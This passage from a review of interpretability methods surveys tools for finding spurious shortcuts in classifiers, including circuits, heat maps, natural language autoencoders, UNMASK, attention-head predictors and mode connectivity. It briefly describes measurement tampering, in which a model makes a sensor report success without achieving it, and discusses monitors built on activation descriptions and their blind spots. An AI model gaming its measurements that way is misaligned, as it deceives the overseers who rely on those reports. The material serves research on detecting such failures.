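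He proposes two ways forward. One is to interpret a feature by its role in a circuit, meaning which features influence it and which it influences. For example, a feature for "true according to smart humans" might depend on features about people and their opinions, while a feature for "true" might not. Nobody has shown that this difference exists, but circuits can reveal differences that don't show in the outputs. Marks and colleagues examined a group of texts in which Pythia-70M correctly predicts the word "to," and found two mechanisms, one that works after words such as "excited" ("excited to") and one that works after an object ("asked us to").

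Marks and colleagues also produced thousands of circuits automatically, which people could use to look up a feature's roles. Marks calls this work "pretty slapdash" and says that not all of the behaviors behind the circuits seem real. It is an open question whether knowing every circuit a feature belongs to would help people understand it. The connections between features can also mislead. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* applied CircuitLasso to GPT-2 Small and found a link between features for hunger and for words ending in "-self," probably because the two often occurred in the same sentences. CircuitLasso infers links from correlations, so a researcher would have to ablate the first feature to learn whether it influences the second.

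The other proposal is to look for problems where the wrong mechanism has parts that are easy to recognize. One example is measurement tampering, where a model makes a sensor report success without achieving it. Suppose a classifier is meant to predict whether the valuables in a vault are still there, but instead predicts what the vault's cameras will show. It has to represent the cameras on every input, and a person could check for that without being able to define truth. This could make interpretation easy in a case that matters, though it doesn't make features easier to interpret in general.

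Both proposals would improve people's knowledge of what a classifier computes, but people would still need another source to learn what its designers intended. If the task had been to label each biography with the person's gender, the same 67 features would have been equally influential, and the researchers would have removed the nursing feature and kept the one for "née." Some features would be hard to classify under either task. For example, a feature for maternity wards relates to a nurse's work but also correlates with gender, so someone has to decide whether a profession classifier should use it. The written task description may not settle this, and inspecting the network more closely won't either.

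### Translating activations into text

A newer group of methods produces descriptions directly, without a list of features for people to label. Anthropic has developed natural language autoencoders, which it trained on Claude models. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains that they consist of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation h into a short English text z, and the second turns the text back into an activation. Training minimizes the average of

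‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the activation that the second model reconstructs from the text. The English text replaces the SAE's list of active features.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that for three Claude models, the reconstructions capture about 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations. The paper points out that this measure only compares activations, so it doesn't show that the text is true. If the first model swapped the words "doctor" and "nurse" in every description, the second could learn to swap them back, and the reconstruction would be just as good. Training was unstable when both models started as exact copies of the model under study, so the researchers first fine-tuned them on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. The descriptions still include verifiably false claims about the input, and according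 to *From Correlation to Cause*, further training doesn't make these less frequent.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes activation oracles as fine-tuned copies of a model that answer questions about its activations. A researcher could give one the activations for a biography and ask whether the person is a woman. But the paper finds that further fine-tuning can leave an oracle with blind spots for specific concepts, so a "no" may mean only that the oracle can't report gender.

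Even correct descriptions would only partly answer which concept a classifier computes. "A biography of a female nurse" mentions both gender and occupation but doesn't show which one the classifier's output depends on. Finding that out requires an intervention, as it does with probes. A description such as "the model considers this statement true" could apply equally well to a feature that represents what smart people believe.

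These tools are improving quickly. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests whether the descriptions reveal knowledge a model has not stated, show that a hint misled it, or expose something it made up. Using activations from several layers and positions, along with other changes, improved the results and reduced the number of false claims. Scores on all the tests rose early in training, but some fell after long training.

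One practical advantage of these descriptions, as *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes, is that any monitor that reads text can also read them. Lindsey's December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has been difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on models in use, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

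## Do explanation tools find unsuspected shortcuts?

Researchers call a classifier's reliance on a spurious feature a shortcut. A developer who already suspects a shortcut, such as the use of gender, only needs to test for it. Discovering an unsuspected shortcut is a different task, because the developer starts with only the classifier and the data. Reading features with SHIFT is one way to do this, but most attempts have used simpler tools that explain individual answers, usually those of image classifiers.

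A tool can be good at discovering shortcuts and still not solve the problem Marks posed. A tool that works by finding examples where the spurious feature and the label disagree will fail if the two agree in all the available data.

### How a heat map works

A heat map colors each part of an image by how much it contributed to the classifier's answer. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a method that starts from the classifier's score for a class, such as "horse," and divides it among the neurons that produced it. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons in the layer below, and continues down to the pixels:

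R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

Here R_j is neuron j's share of the score, and z_ij is the amount neuron i contributed to neuron j. If a neuron with a share of 4 received contributions of 6 and 2 from two pixels, those pixels get shares of 3 and 1. All the pixels' shares add up to the original score.

A heat map shows which part of an image the classifier used, but not which feature it detected there. If the map highlights the lungs in an X-ray, the classifier may have detected disease or the contrast setting of a particular scanner.

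### A photographer's tag on pictures of horses

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network with an older kind of classifier, both trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognized horses accurately on the ordinary test. The neural network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's heat map for the same kind of photograph highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing this.

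Lapuschkin and colleagues checked the finding by editing the photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the older classifier's "horse" score but barely affected the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse." Nobody had suspected the tag until the heat map revealed it, but the edited photographs are stronger evidence that the classifier relied on it.

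Reading heat maps one at a time is slow, so the researchers also developed SpRAy, which groups similar heat maps together. For horses, it found four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the tag, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures. SpRAy also revealed that the neural network used padding to recognize airplanes. The researchers had added this padding at the edges of photographs to make them square, and in airplane pictures it was mostly plain blue. People had missed this shortcut when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that a person still has to decide what the groups mean.

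If every horse photograph had contained a tag, individual heat maps could still have revealed the shortcut, because the tag and the horse occupy different pixels. Grouping the maps would have helped less, because there would have been no untagged horses to compare with the tagged ones.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several research groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 using positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this setup by combining 408 positive X-rays, collected from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the sources was therefore perfectly correlated with the diagnosis.

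In this case, tests on other data revealed the problem before the heat maps did. The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler networks did no better. The drop also remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. These results made spurious features the best explanation, but didn't show which ones the networks used.

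Heat maps suggested some possible shortcuts. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the outline of the heart, and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. DeGrave and colleagues then trained a separate network to make negative X-rays look like positive ones. This network changed the lungs, but it also often added or removed the letters.

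Finally, they edited X-rays by hand. Swapping the letters between one positive and one negative X-ray multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray by about a million and divided the odds for the positive one by about 280. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four had a larger effect on the negative X-ray, and none had a larger effect on the positive one. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners multiplied its predicted odds by about 700.

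The heat maps also pointed to patient position as a possible shortcut, one that tests at other hospitals could miss. Position differed between positive and negative X-rays in similar ways in the American and Spanish data, so a network could rely on it and still do well on both.

These heat maps worked despite the perfect correlation, again because the letters and the lungs are in different places. Other shortcuts aren't confined to one part of the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative cases in COVIDx, a public collection of X-rays. Sharpness affects the lungs as much as everything else, so a heat map can't separate it from disease. The study found these differences with detectors trained for particular shortcuts, so someone had to think of sharpness first. Such detectors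 also test only the data, and a model trained on that data may not use every shortcut in it.

### Planting shortcuts to test the tools

Well-known cases in which a tool revealed a shortcut don't show how often tools miss one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues measured this by training image classifiers on data in which they had planted shortcuts. The classifiers estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays or recognized dog breeds. For each task, the researchers altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag, adding a striped pattern or blurring the background. For example, they put the tag on the X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty.

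They then added the same signal to images that a classifier had assigned to other classes. If more than 85 percent of these moved to the class with the planted signal, they counted the classifier as relying on the shortcut. They counted it as normal if fewer than 10 percent moved for every signal and class. They compared three kinds of explanation:

- Heat maps, made with four different methods.
- Concept scores, which use a linear probe for a concept the user has chosen and measure how the class score changes when the activations move in the probe's direction.
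- Influence functions, which rank the training images by how much they affected the classifier's answer for a given image.

Adebayo and colleagues compared each heat map with an ideal map that highlights only the planted signal. They used a similarity measure that gives unrelated images a score close to 0 and identical images a score of 1. When a bone X-ray contained the tag, maps from classifiers that relied on the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. With background blur, the scores were only 0.13 to 0.21, so even someone who knew about this shortcut could not see it in the maps.

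Heat maps also highlighted the tag when the classifier ignored it. For bone X-rays, the similarity of these maps to the ideal map was between 0.46 and 0.61. On dog photographs, the simplest method scored 0.76 for normal classifiers and 0.71 for those that relied on the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore little evidence that the classifier uses it. Guided backpropagation, which was best at highlighting the tag in bone X-rays, also highlighted it most strongly when the classifier ignored it.

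Concept scores gave fewer false alarms and revealed the tag and the stripes when users tested for them, but they did not reveal the blur. When the concepts included only parts of the hand that radiologists examine, such as the wrist, the scores did not differ detectably between normal classifiers and those with a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues also tried a tool that cuts images into segments to propose concepts automatically. It isolated the tag in only 25 percent of examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur. Influence functions could help only if the user chose an image that contained the shortcut and noticed that the top-ranked training images contained it too.

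They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious features but not the other. The median answers were as follows:

| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
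|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that was warned and saw concept scores clearly rejected the classifier that used a shortcut. The explanations may still have been some help to people without a warning. Those who saw heat maps or concept scores gave the normal classifier a median rating of 4 and the faulty one a 3. That difference might lead a careful developer to investigate further, even if it wouldn't stop the classifier from being used.

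Part of the study is also harder than Marks's problem in one respect, because Adebayo and colleagues modeled an unknown shortcut by comparing explanations for images that did not contain it. A developer with the ambiguous set would have many images that contain the shortcut, since every X-ray of a child before puberty has the tag. The developer would still have to notice that the tag matters, and the false alarms make that harder.

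### Can a machine read the explanations better?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that Adebayo and colleagues' similarity scores are hard to interpret and can't be compared across types of explanation. They replaced the human reader with a classifier that receives an explanation and predicts whether the model being explained uses a shortcut. For each of three planted signals, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They used 70 of each to train this new classifier and the other 30 of each to test it.

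On simple pictures of shapes, accuracy was 72 to 83 percent with heat maps and 80 to 89 percent with influential training images, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Even explanations for images without the planted signal contained some information about the shortcut. For such images from the affected class, accuracy with heat maps was 84 to 90 percent. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain a lot of information about shortcuts that people can't see.

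This contradicts the idea that the explanations are uninformative, but not the finding that people fail to discover shortcuts with them. The new classifier learned from 140 models whose use of the same planted signal was already known, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would recognize a new shortcut.

Researchers who doubt heat maps have also turned to more direct measurements. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) divide an image into 196 patches, delete one at a time, and record how much the classifier's confidence falls. They then divide the average effect of patches outside a human-drawn box around the object by the average effect of patches inside it. A ratio above 1 suggests a shortcut. The method can detect a shortcut that nobody has named, even one present in every image of the class, but it will miss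 any shortcut inside the box.

### Searching text for suspicious patterns

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate both the discovery of shortcuts in text classifiers and the test of whether a classifier uses them. Their method has four main steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation." It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
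2. Statistical tests select the patterns that are associated with a label and check that the association holds in separate data.
3. The method finds examples that contain a pattern but have a different correct label, and checks whether the classifier gives them the associated label unusually often.
4. A language model edits the pattern out of a text while preserving the meaning relevant to the task. A second language model checks the edit, and the method measures how much the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

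On natural language inference, the first two steps produced ten patterns, including known ones such as word overlap. The remaining steps confirmed that BERT used nine of them and that RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, used six. One pattern was strongly associated with a label but affected neither model.

As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to classifiers that label reviews positive or negative. The method found 13 testable patterns across two datasets, mostly opinion words, and confirmed none as shortcuts. This is the right result, because opinion words are part of the task. The result also depends on the language models' judgment of what an edit must preserve. In a direct check of 100 accepted edits for natural language inference, 94 preserved the correct label.

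UNMASK would not work as designed on the biographies of male professors and female nurses. The third step needs biographies that contain "she" but are not about nurses, and there are none. The second step could also discard "contains 'she'", because it can exclude a pattern that appears in too large a share of a class, on the assumption that the pattern is part of the class's definition. The fourth step would still work on its own, since a language model can replace "she" with "he" in a nurse's biography, but a developer would have to skip the steps meant to select which patterns to test.

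### Comparing reliance with co-occurrence

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) look for shortcuts inside vision transformers, a common type of image network. They train a model related to the sparse autoencoder that expresses the network's computation as a graph of connections between features in different layers. They call this graph a concept circuit. For the feature that most influences a class, they compare how strongly another feature is connected to it with how often the two are active together in images of that class.

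| | Often active together | Rarely active together |
|---|---|---|
| Strong connection | "Causal" | "Spurious" |
| Weak connection | "Non-discriminative" | Not labeled |

In a network trained on ImageNet, the method identified graffiti as a spurious feature for freight cars and bird feeders as one for hummingbirds. Both match earlier findings by other researchers, which is encouraging, but two examples don't show how often the method is right.

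There is better evidence that the graph describes what the networks use. Chen and colleagues ablated the ten features with the strongest connections for each of 50 classes. In one network, average accuracy fell from 60 to 22 percent, while ablating random features did not lower it. They also used circuits for individual images to remove background features from a Waterbirds classifier. Accuracy rose from 48 to 71 percent on waterbirds shown on land and fell from 98 to 95 percent on landbirds shown on land. They selected the features by comparing images with land and water backgrounds, so the experiment tested the removal of a known shortcut.

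The rule for discovering shortcuts fails if the shortcut correlates perfectly with the class. If every photograph of a freight car showed graffiti, graffiti would have a strong connection to the class and always be active with it, so the method would classify it as causal. Chen and colleagues try to avoid this by combining images from three datasets, but that only helps if some of those images show freight cars without graffiti. In the ambiguous set of biographies, the method would classify gender and profession in the same way.

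### Shortcuts in sound recordings

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) tested their method on classifiers trained to recognize five kinds of sound. They made five datasets, each with a perfect correlation between one class and an added sound. In the first, every applause clip also contained laughter, and no clip from the other four classes did. The others paired dogs with clocks, birds with wind, cars with male speech, and liquids with female speech. For comparison, they trained five classifiers on clips without the added sound.

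One method explains a classifier's answer by silencing short segments of an audio clip, or adding noise to them, and measuring how the output changes. It keeps only the most important tenth of the clip, and six audio-language models describe the sounds in it. Another language model then looks for descriptions that recur across 30 clips of a class but not in other classes. A description counts only if at least three of the six models support it.

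Testing the classifiers on clips without the added sound showed which shortcuts they had learned. Accuracy, averaged over the target class and all other sounds, fell by 8 to 27 points for applause, birds, cars and liquids. It did not fall for dogs, so that classifier had apparently not learned to use the added clock sound. The method named laughter, male speech and speaking for three of the four learned shortcuts. For birds it produced only "continuous sound," and a person would have to listen to the clips to trace that back to the added wind. The method did not report an added sound for any of the six classifiers that had not learned a shortcut.

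Saying that the method raised no false alarms slightly overstates its performance, because it also reported "beep" and "explosion" for the applause classifier trained without laughter. Bolaños and colleagues attribute "beep" to music that was cut off abruptly and "explosion" to applause that the audio models misidentified. They knew which sounds they had added, but a developer who didn't would have to investigate both descriptions.

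The method works with perfectly correlated sounds because laughter and applause can occur at different moments and a listener can tell them apart. Requiring a description to be unique to one class even helps in this case. A faint microphone hum throughout every applause clip would be much harder to isolate. The method doesn't use the classifier's activations. It makes unfamiliar inputs by silencing parts of familiar ones, so its success supports careful behavioral testing as much as looking inside the model.

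### Making the missing images

Perfect correlations can also arise by chance when a class has few examples. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider an irrelevant feature that is present in half of all images. The probability that it has the same value in all n images of a rare class is

2^(1−n)

If a feature is equally likely to be present or absent in each image of a class, the chance that it is the same in all ten images is 1 in 512. Among 10,000 independent features of this kind, about 20 would be constant across the ten images. Images from the other class can rule out many of these features, but they may not rule out one that is rare in that class, such as a copyright tag.

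One method generates a slightly altered image that changes the classifier's answer. An expert then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the classifier relied on something irrelevant. The expert doesn't need to suspect a particular shortcut, and the original data don't need to include images where the shortcut fails. But the image generator must be able to change the spurious feature without changing the intended one, which may be difficult if it was trained only on images where they occur together. The experiments replaced the expert with a model trained on better data, so they did not test whether a person would give the right answers.

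## Can internals predict behavior on unfamiliar inputs?

A developer could choose between two classifiers without finding the feature each one uses, as long as something in their activations on the ambiguous set reliably predicts how each will label a female professor's biography. Such a biography is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the inputs the classifiers were trained and tested on.

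Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this idea on 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each one had to label strings of brackets "true" or "false." If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n, two rules fit the training data:

- Counting rule: the string is true if o(n) = c(n).
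- Nesting rule: the string is true if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. The string "())(" satisfies only the counting rule, because its third bracket closes something that was never opened:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opened so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
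| Closed so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Violation | no | no | yes | no |

The models differed in number of layers, number of attention heads, weight decay (a training setting that keeps weights small) and random seed. Each labeled at least 99 percent of unseen strings of the familiar kind correctly. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings that satisfied only the counting rule. On these, 66 models always answered "true," as the counting rule requires. Only three always answered "false," as the nesting rule requires, though 28 answered "false" at least 90 percent of the time.

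### Heads that track the nesting rule

An attention head gives each earlier position in the text a weight, which determines how much information the head takes from that position. Li and colleagues looked at the weights from the end of the string, where the model computes its answer. They called a head hierarchical if some threshold separated the weights at violations from the weights at all other positions, with either group above the threshold. The head had to do this on at least 80 percent of the strings that contained both kinds of position.

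Almost all of these heads were one of two types. A violation-detecting head always gives more weight to the violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the last bracket is a violation, and otherwise gives more weight to the other positions. On "())(", a violation-detecting head would give more weight to position 3, and a sign-matching head would give more weight to positions 1, 2 and 4.

The researchers could identify these heads using only familiar strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with a hierarchical head mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. The absence of such a head was less informative, because only 68 percent of the models that mostly followed the rule had one. One-layer models never learned the rule and never had a hierarchical head.

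Part of this success may reflect how the models were built, since most two-layer models leaned toward nesting anyway. Li and colleagues therefore compared the heads with a predictor that knew only a model's depth, number of heads and weight decay. The table shows the AUROC for predicting which models would follow the nesting rule:

| Predictor | New models, familiar settings | New combination of depth and weight decay |
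|---|---|---|
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The training settings predict behavior better than the heads do if a developer has already tested models built in the same way, but they are almost useless for a new combination of settings, where the heads still help. General statistics, such as the largest attention weight, did slightly better than the heads, and using them doesn't require thinking about nesting.

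### A heuristic that shows only on unfamiliar strings

Eighteen models followed neither rule on the unfamiliar strings. They answered "true" if the first bracket was an opening one and "false" otherwise. On familiar strings, this heuristic would be right about every true string but only half of the false ones, for an accuracy of about 75 percent. These models scored at least 99 percent on familiar strings, so they must have been doing something else on those.

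Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic is left over from early training, and that the models learned to suppress it on familiar strings but nothing in training made them suppress it elsewhere. All 18 models had one layer and were trained without weight decay, a technique that tends to remove unneeded circuits. Many one-layer models that ended up with the counting rule also seemed to use this heuristic on unfamiliar strings earlier in training. This fits the explanation, although the researchers did not isolate the leftover circuit.

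These models show that ruling out one concept is not enough to establish the other. The absence of a hierarchical head correctly suggests that a one-layer model does not follow the nesting rule, but it does not imply that the model follows the counting rule. Similarly, a biography classifier could use profession on every familiar biography but rely on some other clue when gender and profession conflict.

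### Predicting a rule while working against it

Li and colleagues next tested whether the heads cause the behavior they predict. They ablated the attention patterns by making every head give equal weight to all earlier positions. Models with violation-detecting heads then followed the nesting rule less often, as expected if those heads help to apply it. Models with sign-matching heads followed it more often, so the attention patterns of these heads make the model worse at following the rule, even though the presence of such a head predicts that the model will follow it. Ablating one head at a time, or replacing its attention with its average pattern, gave the same result.

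This reversal appears when the researchers classify heads by their attention on unfamiliar strings. About a quarter of the heads that match signs on familiar strings pick out violations on unfamiliar ones instead. A developer would have only familiar strings, and when the researchers classified heads by those, ablation tended to reduce nesting in models with either type of head. The effect of ablation is therefore less paradoxical for the heads a developer could find in advance.

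The ablations also show that a test on familiar inputs can reveal little about unfamiliar ones. Making all attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, but it often changed accuracy on unfamiliar strings substantially. The two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suspect that backup circuits compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on others. If so, a developer who ablates a gender feature on the ambiguous set and sees no change has only weak evidence that the classifier will ignore gender when it conflicts with profession.

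### Turning statements into questions

The second experiment used 79 larger transformers, with about 19 million parameters each, that turn English statements into questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary of the main clause. These were the same word in every training sentence, but they differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main one gives the correct "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

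Li and colleagues looked for attention heads in the first three layers that put more than 20 percent of their attention on the main auxiliary just before the model wrote the question. The heads had to do this on at least 80 percent of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had at least one such head, and having one predicted use of the main-clause rule with an AUROC of 0.76. Ablating these heads changed accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average and did not change accuracy on familiar ones.

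The reported precision of 76 percent and recall of 85 percent imply that about 45 of the 53 models that mostly used the main-clause rule had such a head, but so did about 14 of the 26 others. Finding one therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 and raises the probability of the main-clause rule from 67 to 76 percent. One possible reason is that a head that tracks the first auxiliary would also meet the definition, since the main auxiliary always comes first in familiar sentences. The bracket heads don't have this problem, because many familiar false strings contain violations.

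### Did the answer come about in the usual way?

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked a different question about unfamiliar inputs. They studied mainly one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and predicted whether each of its answers was correct. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, builds on the patching experiments that test whether a network implements a hypothesized algorithm:

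1. Use familiar inputs to find the activations that carry an important variable of the algorithm.
2. Run the model on the new input and record its answer and those activations.
3. Patch the activations into k familiar inputs that the model answered correctly.
4. Calculate the share of the k patched runs that give the answer the algorithm predicts.

Suppose a model completes sentences about two people, and the important variable is whether the answer is the first or the second name. Given a new input in another language, the model answers with the first name. The researcher patches the activations recorded on that input into "Anna and Tom went to the store. Anna gave a book to," where the normal answer is "Tom." If the activations clearly represent "first," the model should now answer "Anna." If many such patches fail, the model probably did not reach its answer to the new input in the usual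 way, and the method predicts that the answer is wrong.

The second method, value probing, is cheaper because it doesn't require the k patched runs. Huang and colleagues train a linear probe to read the variable's value from the same activations on familiar inputs. For a new input, the probe gives a probability for each possible value, and the score is

max(p₁, p₂, …, p_m)

If the probe gives "first" a probability of 0.98, the score is 0.98 and the method predicts a correct answer. If the probe gives 0.55 to "first" and 0.45 to "second," the score is only 0.55. A low score can mean the activations lie between the usual values or outside their normal range.

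Huang and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks, with two changes to the inputs of each. The tasks were checking whether a price lies in a given range, completing the sentences about two people, recalling facts (RAVEL), answering multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and following instructions (UnlearnHP). They compared the methods with the model's own confidence and with probes trained to recognize wrong answers. One such probe read the last position of the prompt, and another read the activations that carry the variable. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table shows AUROCs for six of the ten changes, using the best of four versions of the confidence score:

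| Task and change | Confidence | Probe, last position | Probe, variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Two people, new language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Facts, new examples in prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
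| Instructions, greater length | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Instructions, new wording | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, but its advantage was less consistent on familiar inputs. For prices, it scored 0.91 while the probe on the last position scored 0.96, though that probe fell to 0.63 when the currency format changed. Counterfactual simulation's score of 0.86 for prices depends on picking out the word that contains the answer. A simpler version that compared the first few words of the output scored only 0.62.

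Huang and colleagues conclude that the features a model uses are the most reliable predictors of whether it will be right on unfamiliar inputs. Their results support this for counterfactual simulation, but much less for value probing. Value probing uses the same features, but it did worse than the best confidence score on five of the ten changes. Some features in early layers also had strong effects on the output but predicted errors poorly. The researchers think the model computes these features whether or not it answers correctly.

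### Do the two results conflict?

Huang and colleagues found that causal features predict best, while Li and colleagues found useful predictors that have no causal role or even work against the predicted behavior. The findings are mostly compatible because the experiments predict different things. Li and colleagues compare many models and predict which rule each will follow. A head can help predict the rule if the same training conditions tend to produce both, even if the rule doesn't depend on the head. Huang and colleagues compare many answers from one model, so differences in training can't produce the correlation. Their method has to detect whether something went wrong during a particular run, so it makes sense to look at the features that normally produce the answer.

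Huang and colleagues write that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behavior. If this is read as a general law, the heads in the bracket and question experiments are counterexamples, at least for comparisons between models. Li and colleagues do not claim the opposite law. They describe the reversal in the bracket models as proof that such cases exist, and it did not occur in the question models.

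Counterfactual simulation would also be hard to use for choosing between a gender classifier and a profession classifier. It needs the unfamiliar inputs, although not their labels, so it applies only to the relaxed version of Marks's problem. More importantly, it assumes that the usual mechanism is the right one. A gender classifier could label a female professor "nurse" by the same mechanism it uses for every other biography, and the method would predict that the answer is correct. The heads in the bracket models can be found without any unfamiliar strings, and they are direct evidence about which rule a model has learned.

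### Paths between trained models

An older line of research predicts behavior from networks' weights instead of their activations. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, sorted McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT classifiers into separate valleys of low error. For two classifiers with weights θ_A and θ_B, they built a series of intermediate networks with weights

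θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

where α runs from 0 to 1. They then measured each intermediate network's error L on ordinary test examples. The barrier between the two classifiers is the largest value of

L(θ_α) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)]

A high barrier means some mixture of the two networks performs much worse than either network alone. Juneja and colleagues grouped the classifiers using the highest barrier on any part of the path, which they call the convexity gap.

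The classifiers fell into one group of 12 and another of 88. On unfamiliar examples where word overlap misleads, the smaller group averaged 10 percent accuracy and the larger group 30 percent. The smaller group seemed to treat sentences as unordered sets of words, while the larger group took some account of grammar. The grouping used only ordinary examples, so it could in principle identify the worst classifiers without testing them on unfamiliar examples. However, the path between two classifiers doesn't show which of them is better.

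The groups also differed slightly in ordinary accuracy (83.9 versus 84.4 percent), which makes the comparison harder to interpret. On a paraphrase recognition task, the barriers were more closely related to ordinary accuracy than to accuracy on unfamiliar examples. Classifiers built on RoBERTa showed no clear groups.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, went further and argued that if no straight path of low error connects two models, they use different mechanisms. Two models share a mechanism, in their sense, if the same changes to the input leave both models' outputs unchanged. But two networks can lack such a path just because their neurons are in a different order. Suppose one network has two neurons that compute a and b, and outputs a − b. Another has the same neurons in reverse order and outputs −b + a. Their output weights, (1, −1) and (−1, 1),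 average to (0, 0), so the network halfway between them always outputs zero, even though the two networks are equivalent.

Reordering a network's neurons leaves its outputs the same, and so do certain rotations and other transformations of its weights. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) used all of these changes to align independently trained networks, and found straight paths with little or no barrier between pairs of image transformers and pairs of GPT-2 models. A barrier is therefore evidence of different mechanisms only if the researcher has ruled out such transformations as the cause. The groups of classifiers that Juneja and colleagues found are probably not an artifact of neuron order, because the classifiers all started from the same copy of BERT and a search for a better ordering of their neurons found none.

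*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) extends this work to much larger language models. It finds that straight paths can still connect such models, but the results differ between two families, Pythia and OLMo. The paper suggests that training data, starting weights and the course of training matter as well as size. The lack of an error barrier on ordinary examples is also weak evidence about error on other examples. Juneja and colleagues found curved paths along which error stayed almost constant on ordinary examples but rose and fell on the word-overlap examples.

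### The cost of learning what a pattern means

Li and colleagues could measure how well the heads predict the nesting rule because they had 180 similar models and knew how each behaved on unfamiliar strings. A developer with a single classifier and no decorrelated inputs would have to train a set of similar models on a related task, such as telling two other professions apart.

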